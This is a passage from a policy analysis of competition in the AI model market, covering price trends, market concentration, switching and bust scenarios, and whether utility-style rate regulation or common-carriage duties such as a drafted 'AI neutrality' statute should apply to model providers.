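A half-life of 1.10 years means prices fall by about 47% a year. Flagship prices have almost no trend, but this partly depends on how Du sorted the models. Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship model, but the mid-priced trend also includes its launch price of $30 per million tokens, followed by GPT-4o at $5 and GPT-4.1 at $2. If Du counted that series as flagship, flagship prices would probably show a clear decline.

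Du also recorded the prices of 318 models on 28 March 2026. They ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, with a median of $0.27. The trends, however, are based on the much smaller set of 60 prices.

Prices fall much faster when quality is held constant. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to compare models with similar benchmark scores. By late 2025, performance that had been the best available in 2023 cost about a thousandth as much, so its price had halved every three or four months. Customers mostly used the savings to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

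Cheaper technology could explain much of this even without competition. DeepSeek's entry into reasoning models is better evidence that competition affects prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in January 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55, or 96% less. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power, since nobody could have sold R1 profitably at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently so expensive. But a few months later OpenAI charged $10 for its next reasoning model, o3, about 23 times the average price of the ordinary models in Du's data. Competition had cut the price of the old capability, but OpenAI, as the leader, could still charge a premium for the new one. Goldstein and Salib expect roughly this pattern.

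The followers seem to constrain the leaders' prices only weakly, though. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but supply less than 30% of the tokens. Customers may pay more for closed models because benchmarks miss differences in reliability that matter at work, or because they prefer a supplier they already know. In either case, a cheap open-weight model with the same score is a weaker substitute than Goldstein and Salib's argument implies.

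### Market shares and the HHI

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so having many tiny competitors barely lowers the index.

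Du estimates that the HHI for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek reached 13% within 18 months. The decline in the index slowed from 1,343 points in the first year to 925 in the second and 204 in the third.

Du calls a score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated" and therefore sees less urgency for antitrust action. That label comes from older US merger guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, and the Federal Trade Commission said in February 2025 that it would keep using them. By that standard, the market was highly concentrated throughout the period Du studied.

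The guidelines use the index to judge mergers, and a high score is not itself illegal. When the index is above 1,800, a merger that adds more than 100 points is presumed to harm competition. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so one between firms with 10% and 6% of the market would add 120 points and face that presumption.

Du's shares are also uncertain. Du had no data on how much each company sold and estimated the shares from proxies that the paper's methods section does not describe. Shares based on spending look quite different. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that in 2025 Anthropic took 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Those shares give an HHI of about 2,840, well above even the old threshold. Measuring by spending gives more weight to companies that sell flagship models,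 because their tokens are more expensive.

OpenAI, the early leader, has lost ground. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI received half of API spending at the end of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's total revenue was about $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. This suggests that OpenAI's early lead in users and data was not enough to secure the market.

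### Entry, and many hosts for the same model

The number of companies whose models were available on OpenRouter roughly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, and the number of models rose from 253 to 651. But most of the new developers published open-weight models, and the number of companies with closed models stayed fairly stable. Demirer and colleagues attribute the limited competition among closed models to the data, computing power and expertise needed to train one at the frontier. So the figures show that it is easy to enter the market for AI models in general, but they are much weaker evidence about entry at the frontier.

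Prices, market shares and entry are more informative about serving. Independent hosts of an open-weight model all sell the output of the same weights, so differences in research spending don't affect the comparison. If serving were a natural monopoly, the largest host should be able to undercut the others until they left. Instead, the number of companies serving models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them served some of the most popular open-weight models. This fits the earlier cost calculation, in which a small share of demand was enough to fill an efficient cluster.

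The number of hosts doesn't show how they divide the traffic, and some may be losing money. Many also rent their chips from the same few cloud companies, so the number of hosts might not reflect any economies of scale in running data centres.

The hosts' prices are harder to interpret than the number of hosts, because providers with similar prices can have very different costs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an invented example in which one provider has a cost of $0.01 and charges $0.06, while another has a cost of $0.04 and charges $0.07. If the two had to bid for the customer's work, the first would only need to lower its price to $0.04, because the second could not profitably charge less. But bidding would not necessarily pass the first provider's cost advantage on to the customer. If the second provider's cost were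 $0.08, the first could win the work at almost that price, and the customer would pay more than the original $0.06.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond when only one host changes its price for a model. The elasticity was just above one, so a host that cut its price by 10% would serve a little over 10% more tokens and earn about the same revenue. That response is surprisingly weak, given that other companies sell a nearly identical product. At an elasticity of 1.1, the most profitable price would be 11 times marginal cost.

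Markups this large seem unlikely because open-weight models are so cheap. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, and customers probably respond more over weeks or months. Hosts also differ in speed, reliability and privacy, so customers have reasons to stay with a slightly more expensive one. Demirer and colleagues warn that they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

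### How easily customers switch

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models supplied over half of the open-weight tokens on the platform. A year later, no model supplied more than 25%, and the traffic was spread over five to seven models. MiniMax, a new Chinese entrant, went from nothing to substantial traffic in one quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign of "low switching friction".

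However, OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, because a customer connects its software once and can then choose among hundreds of models. Companies that want a choice of models are more likely to use such a service, so its traffic probably overstates how readily other customers switch. OpenRouter staff wrote the study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter.

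Aubakirova and colleagues found that even on OpenRouter, certain groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later. They compare this to Cinderella's glass slipper, because these users seem to have found the first model that fitted their needs and had little reason to look for another.

Demirer and colleagues see both patterns. The leading model usually held its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten most used models at the end of the study had existed ten months earlier. But a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies. A chart of the most popular models would show this as a change of leader, even though Anthropic had kept its customers.

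The share of business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those using several still put over 90% of their use through one. Demirer and colleagues think the remaining use is experimentation. Testing alternatives gives a firm some protection against price rises, because it can move its work to another supplier. It would have more protection if its software already ran well on two models.

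Switching may also become harder. The consultancy Fideres, in *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, accepts that the best model's lead is usually narrow and short, but expects the tools and procedures that businesses build around a model to lock them in. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* makes a similar argument from the history of internet platforms, which were open while they were growing, then became more closed and harder to leave. If AI follows that path, data from 2025 would describe the open phase.

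Customers' need for a frontier model varies by task. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly use models near the frontier, while people who use it for translation or role-play choose much less capable ones. Overall, when tokens are ranked by the score of the model used, even the model at the 90th percentile scores far below the best available.

### Investors' money and today's prices

OpenAI's costs were about 2.1 times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have had to more than double its prices to break even with the same customers. Because many customers would have left, the gap between current and sustainable prices is hard to judge.

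A company can lose money by selling tokens for less than they cost to serve, so that every new customer adds to the loss, or by charging enough to cover serving but not the research needed to stay at the frontier. These two situations have very different implications for prices. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026) describes the first, arguing that AI companies used massive subsidies to inflate demand and can no longer afford them. Anthropic's situation looks more like the second. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly five times its estimated serving cost, though it could still have lost money on heavy users with flat-fee subscriptions.

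In the second case, today's prices could last as long as investors kept paying for research. If they stopped, a developer could cut its research and remain profitable for a while on its existing models, or raise prices and risk losing customers to a competitor that still had funding. We would learn little from either about whether one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several. Low prices and a large number of developers are weak evidence of contestability while so much of the developers' money comes from investors.

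Two of those investors, Amazon and Google, own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and offer competing models. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* reports that Amazon's stake alone added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and argues that such holdings weaken the incentive to compete. The HHI does not account for such holdings. If Google and Anthropic counted as one company in Menlo Ventures' figures, the index would rise by 1,680 points to about 4,520. That is an extreme upper limit, because a minority shareholder does not control Anthropic's prices, but it shows how much the index depends on treating the companies as independent.

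### What a bust could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that the AI industry could consolidate as the railroads did. He argues that the dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first.

American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the economy. Railroads had borrowed heavily to lay track, and many could not pay their debts when traffic fell short. Bankruptcy left the track in place, so stronger companies and their bankers could buy it cheaply and combine the lines into larger systems.

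An AI bust could work in a similar way. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on data centres, fails, and has to sell them for $3 billion. The buyer only needs to recover $3 billion, so it could charge less than the developer did and still make a profit. If several companies bid, the capacity might go to a new competitor. But if only the largest cloud companies have cash during a crash, they will get the equipment, and probably the researchers and models too.

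Unlike the railroads, big technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of their profits. This reassured investors until recently, but it is less reassuring now. West (2026) testified to the US Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley analysts projected that big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half that in cash. Wheeler's scenario requires some of these companies to be strong enough after a crash to buy the others, which is plausible but depends on how much they borrow.

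Open-weight models are one reason the outcome could differ. A bankrupt railroad's track had a single owner, but thousands of people may already have copies of a failed developer's published weights. Hosts could keep selling the model for little more than the cost of serving it. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight research could become the useful asset a bust leaves behind. The article is otherwise pessimistic, predicting that the owners of AI infrastructure will capture gains that earlier infrastructure builders could not. Old weights would also be less useful to customers who need a frontier model.

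Consolidation after a crash would not prove that AI had been a natural monopoly. If five developers became two because three ran out of money, the survivors might have had better access to finance but not lower costs. In that case, regulators would have a stronger case for blocking mergers than for protecting the survivors as utilities. Blocking mergers might be difficult during a crash, because US law sometimes allows a merger when the company being bought would otherwise fail and has no less harmful buyer. That is a practical reason to prepare before a crash, as Wheeler wants.

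### Power during a short lead

Frequent changes in which developer leads do not necessarily protect customers. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which one developer after another takes the lead and enjoys the benefits of a monopoly for a few months.

Annual market shares can make a market look less concentrated than it is at any given time for a customer who wants the best model. Suppose three developers take turns leading for four months each, and the leader always has 60% of the market while the others have 20% each. The HHI is 4,400 on any given day. Over the whole year, each developer has a third of the market, so the HHI is only 3,333.

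Goldstein and Salib would welcome some of this temporary power, because the profits reward innovation. Ramzanali and Rajan worry more about the companies that build applications on the leader's model. A developer with a four-month lead could slow down a competing application or cut off its access, as Anthropic did to the coding startup Windsurf. A better model released later in the year would do little for a startup that had already lost its customers.

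Ramzanali and Rajan also argue that small leads compound into lasting control. The evidence so far is against this claim, since OpenAI's early lead shrank and several companies have since held first place. Ramzanali and Rajan add that the leader might stop changing if models became better than people at improving AI. Market shares from 2023 to 2026 can't rule that out, because people still did much of the research behind the models on the market then.

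## Rate regulation for a model provider

A developer that leads for only a few months can still charge high prices while its lead lasts. Rate regulation is the traditional remedy, and it also gives a public body detailed knowledge of a company's costs and some control over what the company builds. The regulator first has to work out what it costs to supply a model, which is harder than working out what it costs to supply water.

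### How regulators calculate a price

American regulators mostly use cost-of-service regulation, which lets a company collect enough revenue to cover its reasonable costs and pay its investors a fair return. The amount it may collect in a year is its revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide for state utility commissioners from their national association, gives a formula that amounts to this:

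revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. The rate base is the value of the company's assets minus depreciation to date. The return pays interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

A hypothetical AI provider pays no taxes and spends $20 billion a year on operating costs such as electricity and salaries. It has just spent $40 billion on chips, which the regulator expects to last five years, and $10 billion on training a model, which the regulator expects to last one. The regulator allows a 10% return on the $50 billion rate base. The table shows the first year's revenue requirement, in billions of dollars, and how it changes when a single assumption changes.

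| Assumption | Operating costs | Depreciation | Return | Revenue requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 18.0 | 5 | 43.0 |
| The model lasts three years | 20 | 11.3 | 5 | 36.3 |
| The chips last three years | 20 | 23.3 | 5 | 48.3 |
| The allowed return is 20% | 20 | 18.0 | 10 | 48.0 |

The regulator's guess about the model's useful life therefore changes prices by about 15%. Anthropic's dependence on revenue from its newest models suggests a short life is realistic, but a provider can keep selling an old model at a low price for years.

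A longer depreciation life mostly postpones what customers pay. Suppose the provider trains a new $10 billion model every year and its other figures stay the same. With a three-year life, the revenue requirement is $36.3 billion in the first year, $40.3 billion in the second and $44 billion from the third year on. The $44 billion is $1 billion a year more than with a one-year life, because customers also pay a return on the older models. If those older models have lost their users, either customers pay for something nobody uses or investors lose money they expected to recover.

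The allowed return is also open to dispute. Since 1944, the US Supreme Court has held that shareholders in a regulated company should earn about as much as they would on investments of similar risk. Investing in an AI developer is riskier than investing in a water company, which could justify the 20% in the last row. But if the regulator guarantees that customers will cover the developer's costs, much of that risk disappears.

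### Which costs customers should pay

Regulators generally allow a company to recover only prudent spending, and only on assets that are "used and useful". Spending can pass the first test and fail the second. In the 1980s, Pennsylvania refused to let utilities charge customers for nuclear plants they had started and then cancelled, even though the spending was prudent at the time. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1989.

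A failed training run resembles a cancelled reactor, but failure is a much more ordinary part of AI research. Suppose a $10 billion run has a 50% chance of producing a model worth $30 billion to customers, and otherwise produces nothing. The run is worth $15 billion on average, so the developer should try it. If the regulator lets the developer recover its cost plus 10%, but only on successful runs, the developer can expect to recover only $5.5 billion and won't try.

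If the regulator allows the same recovery on failed runs, the developer collects $11 billion either way. It would be just as willing to attempt a run with a 10% chance of success, worth only $3 billion on average. It would also have little reason to aim for an excellent model, since a mediocre one would earn the same return. The regulator could restore the incentive by allowing $22 billion on a successful run and nothing on a failed one, but it would have to know the odds of success in advance.

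Regulators also need companies to report costs in a common form. US electric utilities must provide separate statements for the cost of plant, depreciation, wages, working capital and construction in progress, among others, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Tech Policy Press' *Why the cloud should be a public utility* credits standard accounts and open price schedules with effectively ending the railroads' secret deals. Common accounts would be useful for AI even without price control, because developers don't all count sales through cloud partners the same way. The accounts would also need a rule for dividing the cost of chips that serve customers by day and train models at night.

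### Dividing the bill between customers

After calculating the total, the regulator has to decide who pays it. FERC's *Cost-of-Service Rates Manual* (1999), in which the US energy regulator explains how it sets gas pipeline charges, divides the whole process into five steps:

1. Calculate the revenue requirement.
2. Assign the costs to functions, such as transporting and storing gas.
3. Separate fixed costs from variable ones.
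4. Allocate the costs to groups of customers.
5. Design the prices that each group will pay.

Suppose the regulator allocates the invented provider's operating costs by each group's share of tokens, and the other $23 billion by each group's share of use at the busiest time. Peak demand determines how many chips the provider needs.

| Customers | Share of tokens | Share of peak use | Operating costs | Other costs | Total |
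|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customers | 60% | 50% | 12.0 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Subscribers | 30% | 30% | 6.0 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| Free users | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

Free users account for $6.6 billion of the cost by this method, but only $4.3 billion if the regulator allocates everything by tokens. Because free users don't pay, the regulator has to decide who does. It could charge shareholders if it treats free use as marketing, or paying customers if it treats free use as a public service, similar to the discounts that some utilities give low-income households. The second option would raise paying customers' bills by 18%. One argument for it is that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access to AI, as Wheeler (2026) warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*.

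Subscriptions are easier to accommodate. Utility bills often combine a fixed monthly charge, a charge for each unit used and a charge for peak demand. A model provider could similarly combine a subscription, a price per token and a fee for reserved capacity.

### Why a token is a poor unit for price control

*AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes how AI companies use tokens to track usage and bill customers, and how economists use them to track the spread of AI. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which does the same amount of work whichever power station produces it, a token from one model may be far more useful than a token from another.

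Suppose a model takes 50,000 tokens to fix a software bug and costs $10 per million tokens, so the repair costs 50 cents. A new model needs only 10,000 tokens but costs $20 per million, so the repair costs 20 cents. The customer's bill falls by 60% even though the price per token doubles. A regulator that capped the price at $10 per million tokens would discourage the provider from selling the better model. A provider could also raise its revenue under the cap by making its answers longer.

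The regulator could set a price per completed task, but it would have to define the task and decide whether the model had completed it properly. It could adjust token prices according to scores on a benchmark, but developers would train their models to do well on that benchmark. Computing time on a specified chip is much easier to define and compare, so rate regulation would be more practical for cloud computing than for models.

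### The incentive to own too much capital

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed how this kind of regulation can encourage waste. Let r be the company's true cost of capital and s the return the regulator allows. If s is higher than r, shareholders gain s − r on every extra dollar in the rate base. In Averch and Johnson's model, the company chooses its equipment as if capital cost only

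r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ).

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. With r at 8%, s at 10% and λ at 0.5, the company acts as if capital cost 6%. It therefore uses more capital and less of everything else than the cheapest method would.

Suppose our provider needs more capacity. It can buy another $1 billion of chips, or pay engineers $150 million a year to get the same extra capacity from its existing chips. The chips would cost customers $300 million in the first year, $200 million for depreciation and $100 million for the return on capital. But they would earn shareholders $20 million more than the cost of the capital, while the engineers' salaries would pass through to customers without any profit, so the provider would prefer the chips. For the same reason, it would rather own data centres than rent them,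 which would increase its sunk costs.

Economists argued for decades over whether real utilities behave this way. Rothwell and Eastman pointed out in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* that almost all the tests had used the return companies earned, assuming it equaled the return regulators allowed.

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examines the returns regulators allowed in four decades of price reviews for all the major investor-owned electricity and gas utilities in the United States. When the gap between a utility's allowed return on equity and its cost of equity widened by one percentage point, its capital assets grew by 3–4%. The 2026 version of the paper puts the effect at 2–4%. In the paper's main estimates, allowed returns were one to five percentage points above the cost of equity, and the excess cost consumers an average of about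 $7 billion a year.

Most of that money came from the high return itself rather than from the extra equipment. Utilities also tended to wait longer for their next price review when their current return was favourable, so returns rose quickly when the cost of capital increased and fell slowly when it declined. Some regulators rounded returns to whole numbers, though a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars.

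Overbuilding could be more expensive in AI because chips don't last as long as power lines. At a 10% return, an unnecessary $1 billion power line that lasts 40 years costs customers $125 million in the first year, compared with $300 million for $1 billion of chips that last five years. Unneeded power lines also do little harm beyond their cost, whereas a developer can use spare chips to train more capable models. Anyone who wants slower AI development should therefore be wary of a pricing rule that rewards companies for owning more chips.

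### Price caps and different prices for different customers

A price cap avoids some of these problems by limiting the price directly. Britain adopted a simple version for British Telecom in 1984:

maximum price next year = price this year × (1 + inflation − X).

X is the rate at which the regulator expects the company to become more efficient. With inflation at 3% and X at 5%, the price has to fall by 2%. If the company cuts its costs faster than that, it keeps the difference until the next review, so it has a reason to economise.

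A company can also cut costs by letting quality decline. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka studied 78 American electric utilities between 1993 and 1999, and found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive schemes of this kind but were not necessarily more frequent. Quality standards could offset the effect. An AI provider could more easily reduce quality unnoticed, for example by shortening the model's reasoning or sending some requests to a smaller model.

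Choosing X would also be very hard. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every four months, in line with the recent fall in prices, it drops from $10 to $1.25 in a year and to about 16 cents in two. A regulator that cautiously required the price to halve every year would still allow $2.50 after two years, about 16 times the cost. If the regulator expected too much progress, the provider would lose money on every sale.

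Frequent reviews would limit these errors but also weaken the incentive to cut costs, because the company would soon have to pass its savings on. In a later article on American electricity companies, Joskow notes that no US regulator relies on a simple price cap alone for local distribution. Formal reviews typically come every three to five years and use the company's costs to reset its prices. A model provider's costs could change completely between reviews. State regulators have few staff for this work.

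Neither method settles how much each customer should contribute to fixed costs. A rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey derived for taxes in 1927 recovers them with the least reduction in useful consumption. When demand for each service doesn't depend on the price of the others, the rule is

(p − c) / p = k / e,

where p is the price, c is the marginal cost and e is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%. The regulator sets k just high enough to cover the fixed costs. If serving a million tokens costs $10 and k is 0.4, casual users with an e of 2 would pay $12.50, and businesses with an e of 1 would pay $16.67.

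Charging the businesses more is efficient because they cut their use less when the price rises. But some of them cut it less because they can't easily switch, like the hospital that had built its records system around one model. Under Ramsey's rule, these customers would pay the most, while a regulator concerned with fair treatment would want to protect them.

Special deals can have a similar effect. Martin and Peskoe, in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, argue that American utilities offer data centres special rates and shift the cost of the discounts to the public. A regulated AI provider might likewise give discounts to large companies that could switch to a competitor, and recover the money from customers that couldn't.

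### Whether regulation lowered prices or slowed innovation

George Stigler and Claire Friedland's 1962 study of American electricity is the classic challenge to rate regulation. They compared prices in states with and without utility commissions between 1912 and 1937, allowing for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. They found that regulation had no significant effect on the average price.

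The comparison was rough because cities often controlled prices through franchises in states that had no commission. States also chose when to regulate. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that states that adopted commissions early had lower prices and profits beforehand than states that waited, and that their prices and profits rose after adoption. This suggests that some companies may have welcomed state regulation as protection from stricter city governments or from competition.

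More recent studies use the fact that some states began deregulating power generation in the 1990s and others never tried. Steve Cicala (2015) matched coal plants that left cost-of-service regulation with similar plants that stayed under it. The deregulated plants soon paid about 12% less for coal, so regulated plants were probably careless with costs they could recover from customers.

Customers didn't necessarily benefit from deregulation, though. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in states that deregulated with similar utilities elsewhere. Costs fell after deregulation, but sellers raised their markups by more, so prices increased. Regulation had apparently made production more expensive but stopped sellers from using their market power to raise prices. Price control would therefore help AI customers much more if only one developer were left than while several compete.

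The evidence that price control can delay a new technology is clearer. In 1961 the Southern Railway wanted to cut its grain rates by about 60% using new, much larger hopper cars. Competitors objected, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission suspended the cuts, and the legal dispute lasted about four years. Four years is a short time for a railway, but GPT-4 and the models that replaced its successors were released less than four years apart.

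The design of the regulation also affects investment. Shane Greenstein, Susan McMaster and Pablo Spiller found in 1995 that American telephone companies installed more modern equipment, such as fibre-optic cable, under price caps than under traditional regulation. Price caps let a company keep its savings for a few years, which gives it more reason to invest in efficiency than if it had to pass them on at once.

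### What price regulation could offer oversight

Compulsory cost data may be the most useful part of rate regulation for people concerned about AI safety. A regulator that knew how much computing went to training, internal research and customers could see when a developer was preparing an unusually large model, or using far more AI internally than it sold. It could also see how much the developer spent on safety. Accounting rules would have to define safety spending carefully, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

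Some utilities also need permission before they build. An interstate gas pipeline company must get a Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity from FERC before it builds or expands a pipeline. American states are starting to use similar powers over data centres. Tech Policy Press' *How state utility regulators are shaping AI infrastructure deployment* examines Idaho's House Bill 911, which requires large new users of electricity to have a contract that the state commission has approved.

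Requiring a certificate for data centres or very expensive training runs would let a regulator intervene before the company had spent the money and built the model. It would also counter the incentive to overbuild. But regulators traditionally consider whether customers need the investment, and customers may badly want a dangerous model. The law would have to add a safety test and give the regulator staff able to apply it. A review of several months would be tolerable for a data centre that takes years to build, but it would seriously delay a training run.

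Regulators could also let a provider recover its safety spending from customers. If the hypothetical provider spent $500 million a year on outside testing and monitoring, its revenue requirement would rise by 1.2%. A regulated monopolist would lose nothing by doing this work, whereas a developer in a competitive market would face rivals that could skip it and charge slightly less.

State commissions already have a suitable tool called a rider, which lets a company recover a particular cost without a full price review. Each year the regulator checks the spending and corrects the charge if it collected too much or too little. NARUC warns that guaranteed recovery weakens a company's incentive to control the cost. A provider also earns no profit on safety staff funded through a rider, while it earns a return on chips in the rate base.

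Putting safety equipment in the rate base would correct that imbalance, and power stations provide some evidence of the likely effect. Meredith Fowlie (2010) studied how American coal plants responded to limits on nitrogen oxide pollution, and found that plants under cost-of-service regulation were more likely to install capital-intensive controls than similar deregulated plants. The incentive that leads regulated firms to waste money on capital can therefore also lead them to invest in protection, but it favours equipment over people. An AI provider might buy thousands of chips for automated monitoring when a few dozen independent inspectors would achieve more.

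Guaranteed cost recovery may not be necessary for safety. Catherine Hausman (2014) found no decline in safety at American nuclear plants after states ended cost-of-service regulation and utilities sold the plants, and some measures improved. But those plants remained under a strict federal safety regulator, and their new owners lost money whenever a reactor was shut down. AI developers face weaker safety rules and can keep earning money from an unsafe model, so they might respond differently.

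### Whether a regulator could keep up

Goldstein and Salib describe two ways the government could run a utility system for AI. It could set quality standards for an approved monopolist, or ask companies to bid for the right to supply a product that meets government specifications. They think either "would be a disaster for AI", because officials would have to guess which line of research will succeed.

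In a prudence review, a regulator can judge fairly well whether a utility paid too much for an electrical transformer, but it has no comparable way to judge whether an untested training method was worth $10 billion. Price regulation would also weaken the incentive to try such methods unless the regulator allowed very high returns on success, and those returns would look much like the monopoly profits regulation was supposed to prevent.

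Narechania and Sitaraman argued in 2024 that regulation can encourage innovation by companies that build on AI, and that the present market structure may be holding that innovation back. Sitaraman adds that utility law has often aimed to make essential services reliable and fairly priced so that other businesses would invest. A startup is more likely to build a product on a model if it knows that the supplier can't triple the price once the product succeeds.

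Both arguments can be right, because they concern different companies. A cap on the newest model's price would take money from the developer that took the risk. A stable price for an established model would help its customers and discourage developers less from training the next model.

The pipeline rules offer a way to separate the two. FERC has allowed pipelines to negotiate prices with customers, as long as each customer can choose a cost-based "recourse" service instead. Similarly, a developer could set its own price for its newest model and offer a year-old model at a regulated price. The regulator would still have to estimate costs, but it would already know the older model's training costs, running costs and number of users. Customers that needed the newest model would get little protection, and a developer might let the older one deteriorate unless the regulator tested it regularly.

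## Common carriage for model providers

A fair price doesn't help a customer that the provider refuses to serve. Common carriage deals with refusals directly by imposing a duty to serve. But AI developers turn away some customers and requests to prevent harm, so this duty could take away one of their main safety measures.

### From inns to the internet

English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century, as Ramzanali and Rajan note. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper refused to admit a traveller who arrived late on a Sunday night. The judge told the jury that innkeepers may not choose their guests or insist on a guest's name and address, though they may turn away someone who is drunk or behaves indecently. The jury convicted the innkeeper. Common carriers, who transported goods for the public, had a similar duty, but they could refuse dangerous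 goods or goods they had no room for.

In *Munn v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some regulation of it. This gave American legislatures a reason to extend public control to newer businesses. The principle did not require a single monopolist, since nine firms controlled Chicago's 14 grain warehouses and set their prices together. The case concerned prices and did not create a duty to serve.

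Railroads carried almost everyone's goods but gave secret rebates to favoured shippers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned unjust discrimination and undue preferences, but courts soon weakened it, and Congress strengthened the law in 1903 and 1906. The common carriage duty also had a limit that matters for AI. In the *Express Cases* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could serve the public through one express company, a type of business that sent customers' parcels on passenger trains, and refuse to carry its competitors.

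The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request and banned unjust discrimination. A later amendment made them get permission before discontinuing a service. Customers received equal terms, but AT&T kept its monopoly for decades.

Net neutrality applies the same idea to broadband, so that an internet provider can't block or slow lawful traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to enforce it against Comcast in 2008, after the company interfered with file sharing, and lost in court in 2010. A court struck down most of the FCC's next set of rules in 2014, because they imposed common carrier duties on companies the FCC did not classify as common carriers. The FCC classified them as carriers in 2015, undid that in 2017 and restored it in 2024. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that broadband is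 an "information service" under federal law, so the FCC cannot regulate it as common carriage. California's own net neutrality law remained in force.

An AI model is even harder to describe as a telecommunications service than broadband is. Congress would therefore almost certainly have to pass a new statute to give model providers a federal duty to serve.

### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan drafted such a statute in January 2026. It would bar providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, reliability or the versions of a model they can use. They took the wording from the Communications Act.

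The provider's own applications count as customers. The provider could charge more for faster answers as long as others could buy the fast service on the same terms, but it could not give its own coding agent the fast service at the slow price. A regulator would need the provider's internal accounts to check this.

The draft also bans some practices outright. A provider could not bundle a model with an unrelated product, favour its affiliates when computing power is scarce, charge customers for switching, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on service quality.

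Ramzanali and Rajan's argument is about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the draft has no size threshold. It covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, and it defines the term so broadly that it might cover a two-person startup with a small image classifier. A revenue threshold would be easy to add.

The exceptions need more work. Providers would not have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on government sanctions and security lists, and they could comply with other laws. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but the relevant clause states only that nothing in the law *requires* a provider to protect against malicious or illegal activity. To allow safety refusals, it would have to state that nothing *prevents* a provider from doing so. Under the current wording, a provider would have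 to argue that its refusal was reasonable under the general rule.

Congress could give enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency, and could let states and private parties sue. Ramzanali and Rajan consider other routes, including an FTC rule under existing law, but expect the rule to be challenged in court.

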